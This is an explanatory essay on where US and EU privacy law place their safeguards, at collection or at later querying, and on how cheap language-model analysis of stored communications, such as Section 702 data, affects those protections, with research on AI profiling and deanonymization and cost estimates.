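# Collection, querying and cheap AI analysis: where privacy law places its safeguards

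## What is the difference between collecting data and querying it?

Collection, or acquisition, happens when an organisation first obtains data. For example, a police force receives records from a phone company, an intelligence agency copies an email, or a shop writes down a customer's address. A query comes later, when someone enters a name, phone number or other term into a system that already holds the data, and the system returns whatever matches. "Collection" and "query" also have technical meanings in several bodies of law, and whether a safeguard applies can depend on whether the ordinary or the technical meaning governs.

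Many privacy rules put their main check at collection and regulate later use less. A judge decides whether the police may have a set of records, but usually doesn't decide again each time a detective opens the file. This was easier to accept when reading messages required paid staff, because a large store held far more than any staff could read. Software can now read them cheaply, which raises the question of how much a check at collection still protects people.

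The software is mostly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and can, as a result, summarise a document or answer questions about it. Models process text as tokens, chunks about the length of a short word, and suppliers usually charge by the token. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so a computer can find passages on the same subject even when they share no words. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running searches and using other software.

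### One email, seven stages

Suppose an engineer in Ohio emails an old classmate in Istanbul and mentions a divorce, a new job at a turbine maker and a plan to visit in May. The engineer doesn't know that American intelligence officers have targeted the classmate under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies gather the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone, email and cloud companies.

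The officers first collect the data by directing the email provider to hand over the classmate's messages, and the engineer's email arrives with them. Lawyers call it incidental collection when the government obtains an American's communications because the other party is a lawful foreign target. In a fact sheet, the House Intelligence Committee Democrats put the number of targets at about 350,000 and say the programme captures information on Americans only when a target talks to or about an American.

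A legal check at this stage would keep the email out of the agency's hands. No later safeguard is as strong, since nobody can leak, misread or rediscover a message the agency never had. But the check is also blunt, because someone must decide before anyone knows what the email contains. Under Section 702 that decision concerns the classmate, and nobody asks whether there is reason to read the engineer's mail.

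The email then goes into storage. A deletion deadline would keep it out of an investigation of turbine exports in 2031, but not out of a search next week. While it is stored, software identifies its language, filters out spam, builds an index and perhaps computes an embedding. In discussions of Section 702, "processing" means machine steps like these, which label or organise stored data without showing it to a person or acting on it. A rule on processing could forbid certain labels, such as religion or health, and so make some later questions slow or impossible to answer. Older software could label an email as English, but a language model can label it "recently divorced, works with turbine designs, travelling in May", details that an analyst used to find out by reading.

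Months later an FBI analyst types in the engineer's name. That is a US-person query, one meant to find information about a US citizen, permanent resident or US organisation. A check at this point might be a written reason, a supervisor's signature or a judge's warrant. It would prevent officials from using a store gathered to watch foreigners as a reference file on Americans they had no grounds to wiretap. But the check depends on somebody making a query, and nobody needs to type the engineer's name if a model reads every item in the store (exhaustive analysis).

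Next the analyst opens the email and learns about the divorce. Rules on who may open which records, or software that blanks out Americans' names, can prevent that exposure. An access log may discourage a curious analyst from looking, but it can't block them.

A restriction on use limits what officials may do with information they already know. It might bar prosecutors from using the email in an unrelated trial, or border officers from questioning the engineer about it in May. The last stage is sharing. Without a rule on sharing, a counterintelligence agency can pass a report on the engineer to a tax agency, and the first agency's deletion deadline may not apply to the copies. American surveillance law calls many of these later limits on keeping, using and sharing Americans' information "minimization."

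### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, but "search" has a much narrower meaning there than in everyday speech. Under the Supreme Court's current test, stated in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the government generally conducts a search when it intrudes on something a person seeks to keep private, if society accepts that expectation as reasonable. Lawyers call this a "reasonable expectation of privacy". If a person has no such expectation, officials can look without triggering the Amendment.

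In this case, police investigating an armed robbery at a Virginia credit union had footage of a man who seemed to be talking on a phone, but did not know his name. They obtained a warrant directing Google to produce location records for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google first gave them anonymous records for 19 users. The officers narrowed the list to nine and received more location data for those users, then narrowed it to three and received their names, including Okello Chatrie's. The Court held that the police conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's location data, even though they had asked for only two hours of it.

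So the acquisition was the event that mattered. The Court repeated an older line that a search is "good or bad when it starts", whatever it turns up. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant justified each step of the narrowing. Because Google released new information at every step, each was a fresh collection as well as a step in the analysis. The decision would offer much less guidance if the police had received everything on the first day and narrowed it on their own computers.

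A warrant is an order from a neutral magistrate, who may issue it only on probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonably likely the search will find evidence of a crime. The warrant must also state specifically what the search covers.

Under the third-party doctrine, the police have not needed a warrant to obtain many records held by companies. In two cases from the 1970s, about bank records and dialled phone numbers, the Supreme Court reasoned that people who voluntarily give information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it to the government, and so lose their reasonable expectation of privacy in it. The Court refused to extend the doctrine to phone location records in 2018 and again in *Chatrie*, partly because people can hardly avoid generating such records and do not share them in any normal sense. In passing, it also described emails, documents and photographs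 on Google's servers as things that users reasonably regard as their own. The doctrine still applies to bank records and dialled phone numbers.

Section 702 depends on a different distinction, between US persons and everyone else. *DoD 5240.1-R* (1982), a Department of Defense regulation for military intelligence agencies, gives a typical definition. A US person is a citizen, a known permanent resident, a group made up largely of such people, or a company incorporated in the United States that no foreign government controls. Staff were to treat anyone outside the country as foreign unless they had specific information to the contrary, so an American living in Istanbul could lose the protection because nobody knew they were American.

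The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies regardless of a person's nationality and whether or not anyone searches the data. It covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. A shop is the controller of its customer list even if another firm runs the server. "Processing" has a much broader meaning than under Section 702 and includes collecting, storing, consulting, sharing and deleting data.

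### Where each body of law puts its main check

| | Main check | Rules for later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | At acquisition: a search for evidence of crime generally needs a warrant | The warrant's terms may limit later searching; beyond that, few settled rules for data the government lawfully holds |
| Section 702 | Before collection: yearly court approval of the procedures, with no separate order for each target | Querying procedures and minimization |
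| GDPR | At collection: the controller needs a legal ground and a stated purpose | The purpose rule follows the data, and limits on storage also apply |

Only the first row comes close to a pure collection rule. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, openly defends that model, arguing that the government needs no warrant to read information it already lawfully owns. It compares this to an FBI tax-fraud investigation, in which agents can get the suspect's returns from the tax authority without a warrant. The comparison works for tax fraud. For most other crimes, though, Congress put a check well after collection by requiring investigators, under federal tax law, to get a judge's order before they see a return the government already holds.

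Section 702 has such checks too. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification describing their procedures. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) reviews it and may approve surveillance for up to a year. The agencies can then direct companies to assist without returning to the court for each target. Older parts of FISA require the government to show probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Because Section 702's check on collection is looser, its rules for what happens afterward matter more. The certification must include querying procedures, which the court tests against the Fourth Amendment, and FBI staff usually need a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before running a US-person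 query.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that transition rules keep existing court authorisations in force until they run out. Lawmakers and congressional aides say the FISC gave a one-year authorisation in March. The companies must still hand over data, the court still supervises, and the querying rules still apply. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that Congress had not renewed the law by 4 December. In November, Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reported a push to revive it through the annual defence bill. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target once the authorisation ends.

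The GDPR goes furthest in regulating what happens to data after collection. Under its principle of purpose limitation, a controller that collects data for stated purposes may not process it further in ways incompatible with them. A shop that took an address to deliver a parcel must consider whether a new use is compatible with that purpose before using the address in a model to estimate customers' incomes. However, national security falls outside the regulation, and police forces in the EU work under a separate directive, so the GDPR would do little to protect the engineer's email in an American intelligence database.

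### When does data count as "collected"?

All these schemes rely on a shared understanding of when collection happens, but American military intelligence used an unusual definition for more than thirty years. Under the Department of Defense's 1982 regulation, information counted as "collected" only once someone working for a military intelligence agency had received it, on official business, in order to use it. Data acquired by electronic means counted as collected "only when it has been processed into intelligible form".

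The definition mattered because the limits on gathering information about Americans applied to collection. Military agencies could collect information identifying a US person only if they needed it for an assigned function and it fell into a listed category. If the engineer's email sat unopened among a million others on an agency's server in 1995, the agency had it in the ordinary sense and could keep it there. But under the regulation's wording, nobody had collected the email until an employee received it for use, so the limits on collection did not yet apply. The definition had moved the check from the first of the seven stages to around the fifth.

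The agencies knew that the regulation's definition of collection differed from the ordinary one. The Intercept (2014) published part of an intelligence employee handbook that the American Civil Liberties Union had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The handbook set the regulation's definition beside an Army dictionary's, in which collection is the process of gathering information, so that the ordinary meaning would not mislead new staff.

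In 2016 the Defense Department replaced these rules with a manual, DoDM 5240.01, which counts information as collected at an earlier point, when a defence intelligence component receives it, whether or not the component keeps it. There are exceptions, for example for information that only passes momentarily through a component's computers. Under the manual's definition, the same email on the server is collected on the day it arrives.

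"Query" can also be redefined. Under Section 702, it means using one or more terms to retrieve stored communications or data about them. In April, the House Rules Committee (2026) posted a proposed amendment that would have widened the definition to any technique, "whether manual or automated", for detecting or retrieving stored information, but not a person's reading of the results. An analyst who searches for a name makes a query under either definition, but telling a model to go through everything and flag whatever looks suspicious fits the proposed definition much more easily than the existing one.

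Suppose an AI model reads ten million stored messages and gives an employee a one-page summary. Under the older 1982 definition of collection, an agency lawyer could have argued that only the summary had been collected, because it was the only thing anyone had received for use. That argument fails under the 2016 manual, because all ten million messages count as collected from the day they arrive. But the rules on querying, retention and use determine whether the model may read them.

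## How far did the law rely on analysis being expensive?

For most of the history of surveillance, no agency could have read all ten million messages in a store like that. Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* that an FBI agent of average experience costs about $50 an hour. At one message a minute, the agent would need about 167,000 hours, or 64 working years, at a cost of more than $8 million.

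Sums like this are the basis of an argument that the cost of analysis was an unwritten safeguard. Agencies never had the staff to watch everyone, so they had to choose targets and usually needed some reason for each choice. Lawmakers and judges saw no need to forbid mass analysis, because nobody could afford it. If the argument is right, cheap analysis removes this safeguard without a vote by any legislature.

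Few people would dispute that labour was scarce. It is much harder to show that lawmakers and judges relied on that scarcity, because people seldom write down why they did not make a rule.

### Public facts in scattered files

In *DOJ v. Reporters Comm. for Free Press* (1989), the Supreme Court explicitly valued the protection people get when records about them are hard to gather. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the FBI for Charles Medico's criminal record, or "rap sheet". A state crime commission had described Medico's family company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime figures. The journalists wanted only what was already on the public record, but finding it without the FBI could have meant searching police and court files in many places. The FBI had already compiled such records on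 some 24 million people, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed an appeals court's disclosure order. In *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989), the U.S. Department of Justice called the result "strikingly broad". According to the department's guidance on the ruling, the Court found a strong privacy interest in "compiled computerized information" and in the "practical obscurity" of what a rap sheet contains. Practical obscurity is the protection people have because scattered information is hard to find and combine. Several state courts later used the decision to distinguish paper records from compiled databases, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

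But the Court was interpreting an exemption in a disclosure law, not the Constitution. The ruling also protected Medico from CBS but not from the FBI. The FBI kept the compiled file, so his records were no longer practically obscure to it, and it could still share the file with other police forces.

In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, the legal scholar Surden (2007) developed a broader theory of such protections. Some barriers, such as a landowner's fence, are built on purpose. Others, which Surden calls "latent structural constraints", exist only because an activity happens to be slow or expensive at the time. Paper court records, for example, contained sensitive information such as social security numbers. To find it, a stranger had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and look through what might be thousands of pages. This was too much work for people to do often, so society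 could manage without a law against it. Once courts put searchable records online, the barrier largely disappeared.

Surden compares this change to the repeal of a privacy law. In one standard legal theory, a person has a right when other people have a duty to refrain from doing something. If high costs make them refrain just as reliably, the person has something much like a right. It may even work better, because a high enough cost prevents the conduct, whereas a law mostly relies on the threat of punishment afterwards. But a new technology can quickly remove this protection.

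Surden argues that the absence of a law doesn't show that anyone decided to leave people unprotected, because policymakers may not have noticed what was protecting them. That is persuasive, but the absence of a law doesn't show that they relied on analysis being expensive either. They may never have considered the practice, or may have thought it harmless. Surden accepts that society must still decide which of the lost protections it wants back. High costs also block useful work. Slow searches through court files, for example, would have hindered journalists as well as identity thieves. Surden therefore wants lawmakers to restrict only conduct they know to be undesirable.

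### The price of following a car

Surden doesn't say how far a cost must fall before the law should respond. Bankston and Soltani proposed such a threshold for location tracking, after estimating what it would cost federal agents to follow a suspect by different methods.

Covert pursuit takes about five agents, since a suspect can easily spot or lose a single agent. With a beeper, a radio transmitter hidden in the suspect's car or belongings, two agents in one car can follow the suspect. A GPS device takes four hours of agents' time to install and remove, plus a monthly fee of about $40. Phone companies charged their own rates for a customer's location.

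| Method | Cost per hour, one day | Cost per hour, 28 days | Total, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Beeper | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location from phone company | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

Under their rule of thumb, a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs no more than a tenth as much as the old one. Tracking a suspect with a beeper costs more than a third as much as tailing them with five cars, so police could use a beeper on public roads without a warrant. GPS tracking falls below the threshold even when it lasts a single day, and over 28 days it costs about one three-hundredth as much as a beeper.

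These results fit the Supreme Court's cases, but the fit isn't independent evidence for Bankston and Soltani's threshold, because they derived it from those cases. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court let police follow a beeper on public roads without a warrant. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), five justices thought that 28 days of GPS tracking invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, partly because such tracking had once been too expensive to be common.

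The evidence is more convincing that cost limited how many people could be under surveillance. At the time of *Jones*, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use. Following that many people covertly with five agents each would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 in the whole bureau in 2013.

Bankston and Soltani admit that their tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Their test could also miss gradual falls in cost, because they compare each technique with the previous generation. Two fivefold falls in a row would make tracking 25 times cheaper, but neither would cross the threshold.

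They also estimate only the cost of obtaining locations, not of studying them afterwards, and leave data mining for later work. The tenfold test extends easily to reading, since a language model can read a short message for far less than the 83 cents a minute of an agent's time costs. The legal consequence is less clear, because a warrant for GPS tracking controls whether the police get the data at all, but an agency with a store of messages already has them.

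### Do courts correct for cheaper surveillance?

Kerr (2011) argues in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that judges have been responding to such changes for generations. Judges tighten the rules when new tools or habits make evidence much easier for the government to get, and loosen them when evidence becomes much harder to get, to try to restore the earlier balance of power. Kerr starts from an imagined "Year Zero" in which neither police nor criminals have any tools.

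In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents in the street pointed a thermal imager at a house to look for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. Without the imager, they would have had to enter the house to learn how warm it was, and the Court held that the scan was a search. In the 1920s, by contrast, judges expanded police power in response to a new technology. Cars let bootleggers carry alcohol quickly and out of sight, so judges allowed police to search a car without a warrant if they had good grounds to think it held contraband.

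*Knotts* is unusually direct evidence that judges put off a rule because they saw no need for it yet. The defendant warned that if police could use beepers without a warrant, they could track anyone in the country around the clock. The Court replied that if "dragnet type law enforcement practices" ever occurred, there would be "time enough then" to consider other principles. The Court didn't mention money, but police in 1983 could not have afforded to track everyone.

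Kerr thinks courts are usually right to wait before writing rules for a new technology, because those rules can go wrong when the technology changes. He thinks the Supreme Court should generally hold off until the technology, its uses and its effects on society have settled. That could take a long time with AI models, and agencies could use them under the old rules in the meantime.

Slobogin (2011), another law professor, doubts in *An Original Take on Originalism* that the courts have kept any such balance, because *Knotts* and the 1970s decisions on bank records and dialled phone numbers gave the state more power than it had in the eighteenth century, with no tighter rules in return. Eighteenth-century investigators would have needed superhuman abilities, or hundreds of colleagues, to learn as much. Slobogin also finds the starting point unclear. In colonial times, smoke from fires showed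 people outside which parts of a house were warm, so a judge trying to restore the colonial balance might have allowed the thermal imager. Kerr's account of the theory also fitted either outcome in *Jones*, which the Court had not yet decided.

Kerr later replied, in a passage that Bankston and Soltani quote, that courts can start from any point before the technology changed and need not return to the eighteenth century. That makes the theory easier to apply, but it also gives judges more freedom to choose the baseline that suits them. Kerr's main examples concern the rules for how police obtain evidence. Even if courts adjust those rules, they may not create new ones for analysing what the government lawfully holds.

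### Early fears and quiet acceptance

Lawmakers began restricting the use of personal records while analysis was still expensive, which suggests that they did not rely entirely on cost. In 1973 a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) was already worried about computer files on people. Its report, *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed a code of fair information practices. The code would ban secret systems of personal records, let people find out what their records contained and correct them, and require organisations to get people's consent before using information for a new purpose. The consent requirement would apply well after collection. Congress put much of the code into the Privacy Act of 1974, which covers federal agencies, but let those agencies disclose records without consent for "routine uses" that they had announced in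 advance.

Thirty years later, Congress stopped a large analysis project before it was working. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme called Total Information Awareness to search huge collections of records, such as purchases and travel bookings, for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. Congress cut off its funding in 2003 after a public outcry, but let work on some analysis tools continue for foreign intelligence.

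Lawmakers didn't simply assume that analysis would always be too expensive. Falling costs, or the prospect of them, seem to have prompted their concern. The HEW committee was responding to computers that made records easier to search and combine, and Congress was responding to a plan to do on a vast scale what investigators hadn't been able to do by hand.

Policing has also often become cheaper without any new legal restriction. In *United States v. Garcia* (2007), a federal appeals court applied the old beeper rule to GPS tracking of a single suspect's car and did not rule on mass tracking. Simmons (2013) quotes the court's remark that there is a trade-off between security and privacy, "and often it favors security". Judges who take that view may see cheaper surveillance as a benefit that the law need not offset.

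*Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that privacy law uses social norms to decide what counts as a violation, but people can get used to being watched, and the law contributes to this by ignoring small intrusions. On this account, if analysis spreads gradually, people may come to expect it before any court objects.

The high cost of surveillance never gave much protection to someone an agency was determined to watch. In the 1960s the FBI found the staff to tap Martin Luther King Jr.'s phones and bug his hotel rooms. Cost limited how many people the bureau could watch, but it didn't ensure that the bureau chose them for good reasons.

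### If cost was only one reason

The law had other reasons to concentrate on collection, and they still hold when analysis takes little labor. The Fourth Amendment grew out of anger at officers who entered homes and took papers. A judge can assess a search of a house as a single event with a date and an address, while analysis may continue for years inside an agency. Police also often have good reason to reuse evidence, as when they use a fingerprint lawfully taken in one case to solve another.

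A fall in cost therefore doesn't prove that a collection rule has failed. Anyone who wants a new restriction has to identify something that high costs used to prevent and explain why the law should prevent it now. The case would be easy to make if a model searched all the Americans' emails in the store, including the Ohio engineer's, for signs of unpaid tax, because officials gathered those messages to learn about foreigners. It would be harder to make if the model only sorted the messages by language, since older software already did that.

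The right remedy also depends on how scarcity protected people. If it did so mainly by limiting how many people the government could watch, the law could set a limit directly. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes a cap on how many searches and seizures police may carry out in a given period. A similar cap on how many people's messages a model may read would once again force an agency to choose its targets. But it would have done little for King, whom the FBI would probably have put near the top of its list. Protecting someone in his position requires a rule about which reasons justify surveillance, and someone outside the agency to enforce it.

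## What can current AI models extract from stored data, and at what cost?

In late 2026, a language model could read a year's worth of Section 702 messages for about $15,000 to $1.5 million at public prices, depending on the model. Human readers would cost around $200 million. Unlike a keyword search, a model can also judge what a message means or combine several messages into a profile of their author. But models make mistakes, and across hundreds of millions of messages, even a small error rate means millions of innocent ones are flagged as suspicious.

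### Matching words and judging messages

An ordinary search uses an index that lists which items contain each word. An analyst who types "turbine" gets the Ohio engineer's email and every other message that uses the word. The search misses a message that mentions only "the blades we make for power stations", as well as anything else the analyst didn't think to ask for.

In exhaustive analysis, a model reads every item and answers a question about each one. An agency might ask whether the writer works with sensitive technology and is going through a difficult time. The engineer's email doesn't state either directly, but the model may be able to infer both from its mentions of a turbine maker and a divorce. The model can also recognise that an email, a chat message and a hotel booking probably belong to the same person, and write a profile with conclusions that don't appear in any of the three.

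Once a computer has built an index, each search costs almost nothing, whereas a model may have to read the whole store again for every new question. A large system can save money by working in stages. Software computes an embedding for each item and for the question, then shortlists the items whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. A cheap model reads the shortlist, a more capable one checks the best candidates against other records, and a person gets a summary.

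The shortlist can leave out the right item, though. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to match Reddit users' older comments with their newer ones. The 15 closest candidates included the right person only about 80% of the time, and no later stage could recover the missing matches. An agency that can afford to have a model read everything avoids this problem.

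### What a model can learn about one person

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments from 520 profiles on Reddit, a discussion site where most people write under invented names. They asked the models to guess eight facts about the writers, including age, income, location and relationship status. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, the writer complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers often make that manoeuvre.

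Staab and colleagues couldn't check the answers with the writers. They labelled the profiles themselves, using web searches for the hardest cases, so an answer counted as right if it agreed with a careful human reader's. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether models notice things that people would miss. It does show that they can do similar work at about a hundredth of the cost and in a 240th of the time.

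By 2026, researchers were testing AI agents that searched for personal information themselves. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one that starts with a person's name and employer, searches the web, and uses each new fact to plan the next search. They tested it with several models on 30 consenting computer scientists and checked every fact by hand. Human experts also did the agent's job for comparison.

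| Who did the search | Facts per person | Correct | Wrong facts per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 0 | 18 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 | 5 minutes |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 7 | 21 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 21 | 14 minutes |

A profile cost less than $3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent found far more than the experts did, but a typical profile also contained several false statements that a reader could not easily identify. GPT-4.1 found only a few more facts than Gemini 2.5 Pro and made about three times as many errors.

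Chen and colleagues then profiled 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds, who checked their own results and confirmed 92% of the facts. One volunteer had posted about cafés and restaurants in two cities. The agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute and where their family lived from the places and times of the posts, and estimated their wealth from the restaurants' prices, though no single post had revealed any of these facts.

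About half of the people in these tests were academics, who leave an unusual amount of information online. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may be close to an upper limit for public data. Private email could reveal more, because people tell friends things they would never publish, but none of these experiments used it.

### Putting names to anonymous text

Deanonymization means identifying the person behind data that carries no name. In the 2000s, Netflix released film ratings without names, and two researchers identified raters by matching the ratings to public reviews. Their method needed structured data, such as scores and dates. Lermen and colleagues asked whether language models could do the same with ordinary writing.

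The researchers first took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web access a description of each person based on their posts. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and usually gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

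These users had chosen to make their names public, so they were probably easier to find than someone with a reason to hide. The researchers also tried the agent on interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had released with parts redacted. The agent named 9 of 33 scientists correctly, as far as the researchers could tell, and apparently misidentified two others.

Another of their experiments is closer to what an agency with its own stored data would do, because the system matched people between two fixed collections and didn't search the web. It had to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set strictly enough that 99% of its matches were right, it found 45% of the people. A version of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

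Success depended heavily on how much a person had written. In a test with Reddit users who discussed films, the researchers allowed one match in ten to be wrong. The system found 3% of the people who had mentioned just one film in both sets of posts, but 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

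Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether AI agents could identify people from the Netflix ratings. In the version with the fewest clues, the agents identified 79% of people, compared with 56% for the older method. In separate tests, agents sometimes linked records to a named person while doing another task, without being asked to identify anyone. A legal rule that applies only when an analyst asks for a name would not cover those cases.

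The newest of these experiments, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), is also the best suited to counting errors, because the researchers knew the right answer for every interview. They had a model write 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, then tested whether 15 model set-ups could identify those people. The best five each identified 47% to 48% of them, and two of those five used models that anyone can download and run. Without web search, three downloadable models could still name 15% to 28% of the people using only what they had learned in training.

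Wen and Li masked the names, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify, and 85% of them could still be identified by at least one model. Telling the models to protect privacy worked better and cut the success rate from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had come across it while searching. An agency would therefore need to record what a model retrieved as well as the answer it gave the analyst.

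The 47% figure is a poor guide to the risk for an average person, because Wen and Li chose people with a public profile. When they tried to identify the people in all 1,250 real interviews Anthropic had released, they found matches that held up to checking for only 43 interviews, or 3.4%. Some correct matches may have failed the checks, since nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the right answers.

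An agency reading messages collected under Section 702 often already has a name, phone number or email address, so the results on profiling matter more there than the results on identifying people. The identification results matter most for data that was supposedly anonymized before it was sold or shared.

### The bill for 250 million messages

In 2011, Judge John Bates of the FISC wrote that the National Security Agency was collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702. That total roughly fits the government's own count in *Govt Letter to FISC with Additional Information re 702* (2011), which was 140,974,921 communications for the first half of that year, or about 282 million a year at that rate. The journalist Charlie Savage suggested in *Do the upstream v. Prism collection numbers from Judge Bates' 2011 opinion add up?* (2016) that the judge's total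 might be wrong. In *Don't cite the Prism v. Upstream collection numbers* (2017), he also warned against using the judge's breakdown of the total by collection method.

A reasonable round number for 2011 is 250 million messages, though today's total could be very different. At 500 tokens each, or roughly 375 words, they would total 125 billion tokens. This estimate also assumes that the model writes 20 tokens about each message, enough for a yes or no and a brief explanation. The table uses prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* page and from OpenAI, and the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani estimated for an FBI agent.

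| Reader | Price per million tokens read / written | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $12,500 | $2,500 | $15,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $1.2 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $1,250,000 | $250,000 | $1.5 million |
| People, one message a minute | n/a | n/a | n/a | $208 million |

The human readers would need about 4.2 million hours, or 2,080 working years of 2,000 hours each (about 1,600 years at an FBI agent's longer hours). The cheapest models would cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the human readers. Reading one person's 10,000 stored emails would cost about 50 cents with a cheap model and $40 with Claude Fable 5.2.

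The bill could be higher if the model reasons at length before it answers, as the most capable models often do, because companies charge for that text too. If Claude Fable 5.2 wrote 500 tokens about every message, the writing alone would cost $5 million. Pictures, recordings and long attachments would add more. An agency also couldn't send classified messages to an ordinary commercial service, so it would have to pay for secure computers, on which it could run a downloadable model. Companies that host one such model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, charge about 9 cents per million tokens read, according to Flavio Copes' *Model prices* (2026), which suggests that the computing itself is cheap.

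An agency could also lower the cost by using Anthropic's half-price rate for large jobs that can wait, and by asking a model several questions in a single reading. Older experiments would cost less to run now. Chen and colleagues' agent used about 565,000 tokens per person with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if every token were billed at Claude Haiku 5.5's output price, that would cost 28 cents per person, plus about a cent for each web search. However, a model that cheap might make more mistakes.

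Prices have also been falling fast. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80% in July, to 20 cents per million tokens read. By November, the model's successor cost 10 cents. The price of reading the 250 million messages with OpenAI's cheapest model therefore fell from about $125,000 to $12,500 in around four months. Bankston and Soltani's test could miss this tenfold drop because it came in two smaller steps, a fivefold cut and then a halving. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, OpenAI said that large-scale document analysis "can become economical to run broadly".

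### Most flags would be wrong

Suppose that 2,500 of 250 million messages matter, or one in 100,000, perhaps because they're about a planned attack. Suppose too that the model flags 99% of the messages that matter and ignores 99% of the rest. It would find 2,475 of the 2,500, but it would also flag 1% of the other messages, or about 2.5 million, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. Checking the 2.5 million flagged messages by hand would also take about 42,000 hours, at a minute each, and cost $2.1 million. That is more than it would cost to run any model in the table on the whole store.

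A second pass can help a great deal. The agency could have its best model look at only the flagged messages and set it to reject anything doubtful. With Claude Fable 5.2 writing 500 tokens about each, this would cost around $60,000. The results would depend on how strict the second pass was:

| Stage | Messages that matter, still flagged | Innocent messages still flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
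| First pass | 2,475 | 2,500,000 | 0.1% |
| Second pass, also 99% accurate both ways | 2,450 | 25,000 | 9% |
| Stricter second pass, which keeps 90% of the messages that matter and 0.1% of the innocent ones | 2,228 | 2,500 | 47% |

The stricter pass loses about 250 of the messages the agency wanted, but nearly half of its flags are correct. These figures assume that the two passes make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. If the first model misclassifies a dark joke as a threat, the second may do the same. If every model misclassified a tenth of the innocent messages flagged in the first pass, those 250,000 messages would still be flagged after any number of passes, and fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct.

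When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles using embeddings alone, they found 4.4% of people at the strictest setting. Having models compare the candidates and check the best one raised this to 45%. Wen and Li used a simpler filter, keeping only the names that a model labelled as high or very high confidence. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, the share of names that were correct rose from 18–45% to 89–97%. The filter also removed correct names, including most of them with some models.

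In many of these tests, though, there was a right answer to find for every person. A store in which almost nothing matters is a harder test. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision, the share of a system's matches that are right:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of the people searched for who have a match in the collection. For those people, TPR is how often the system finds the right match, and FMR is how often it picks a wrong one. FPIR is how often it reports a match when none exists. If π is tiny, the last term dominates, so the system needs an extremely low FPIR to be of any use.

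Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system could find 9% of those people, with 90% of its matches correct. To do so, it could give false matches to no more than about one in a million of the people who had none. But they had tested it on only 5,000 such people. One false match among them would have cut the share of matches that were correct to about 4%, so the result depends on the system having made none at its strictest setting. The absence of false matches is encouraging, but 5,000 people are too few to establish an error rate of one in a million.

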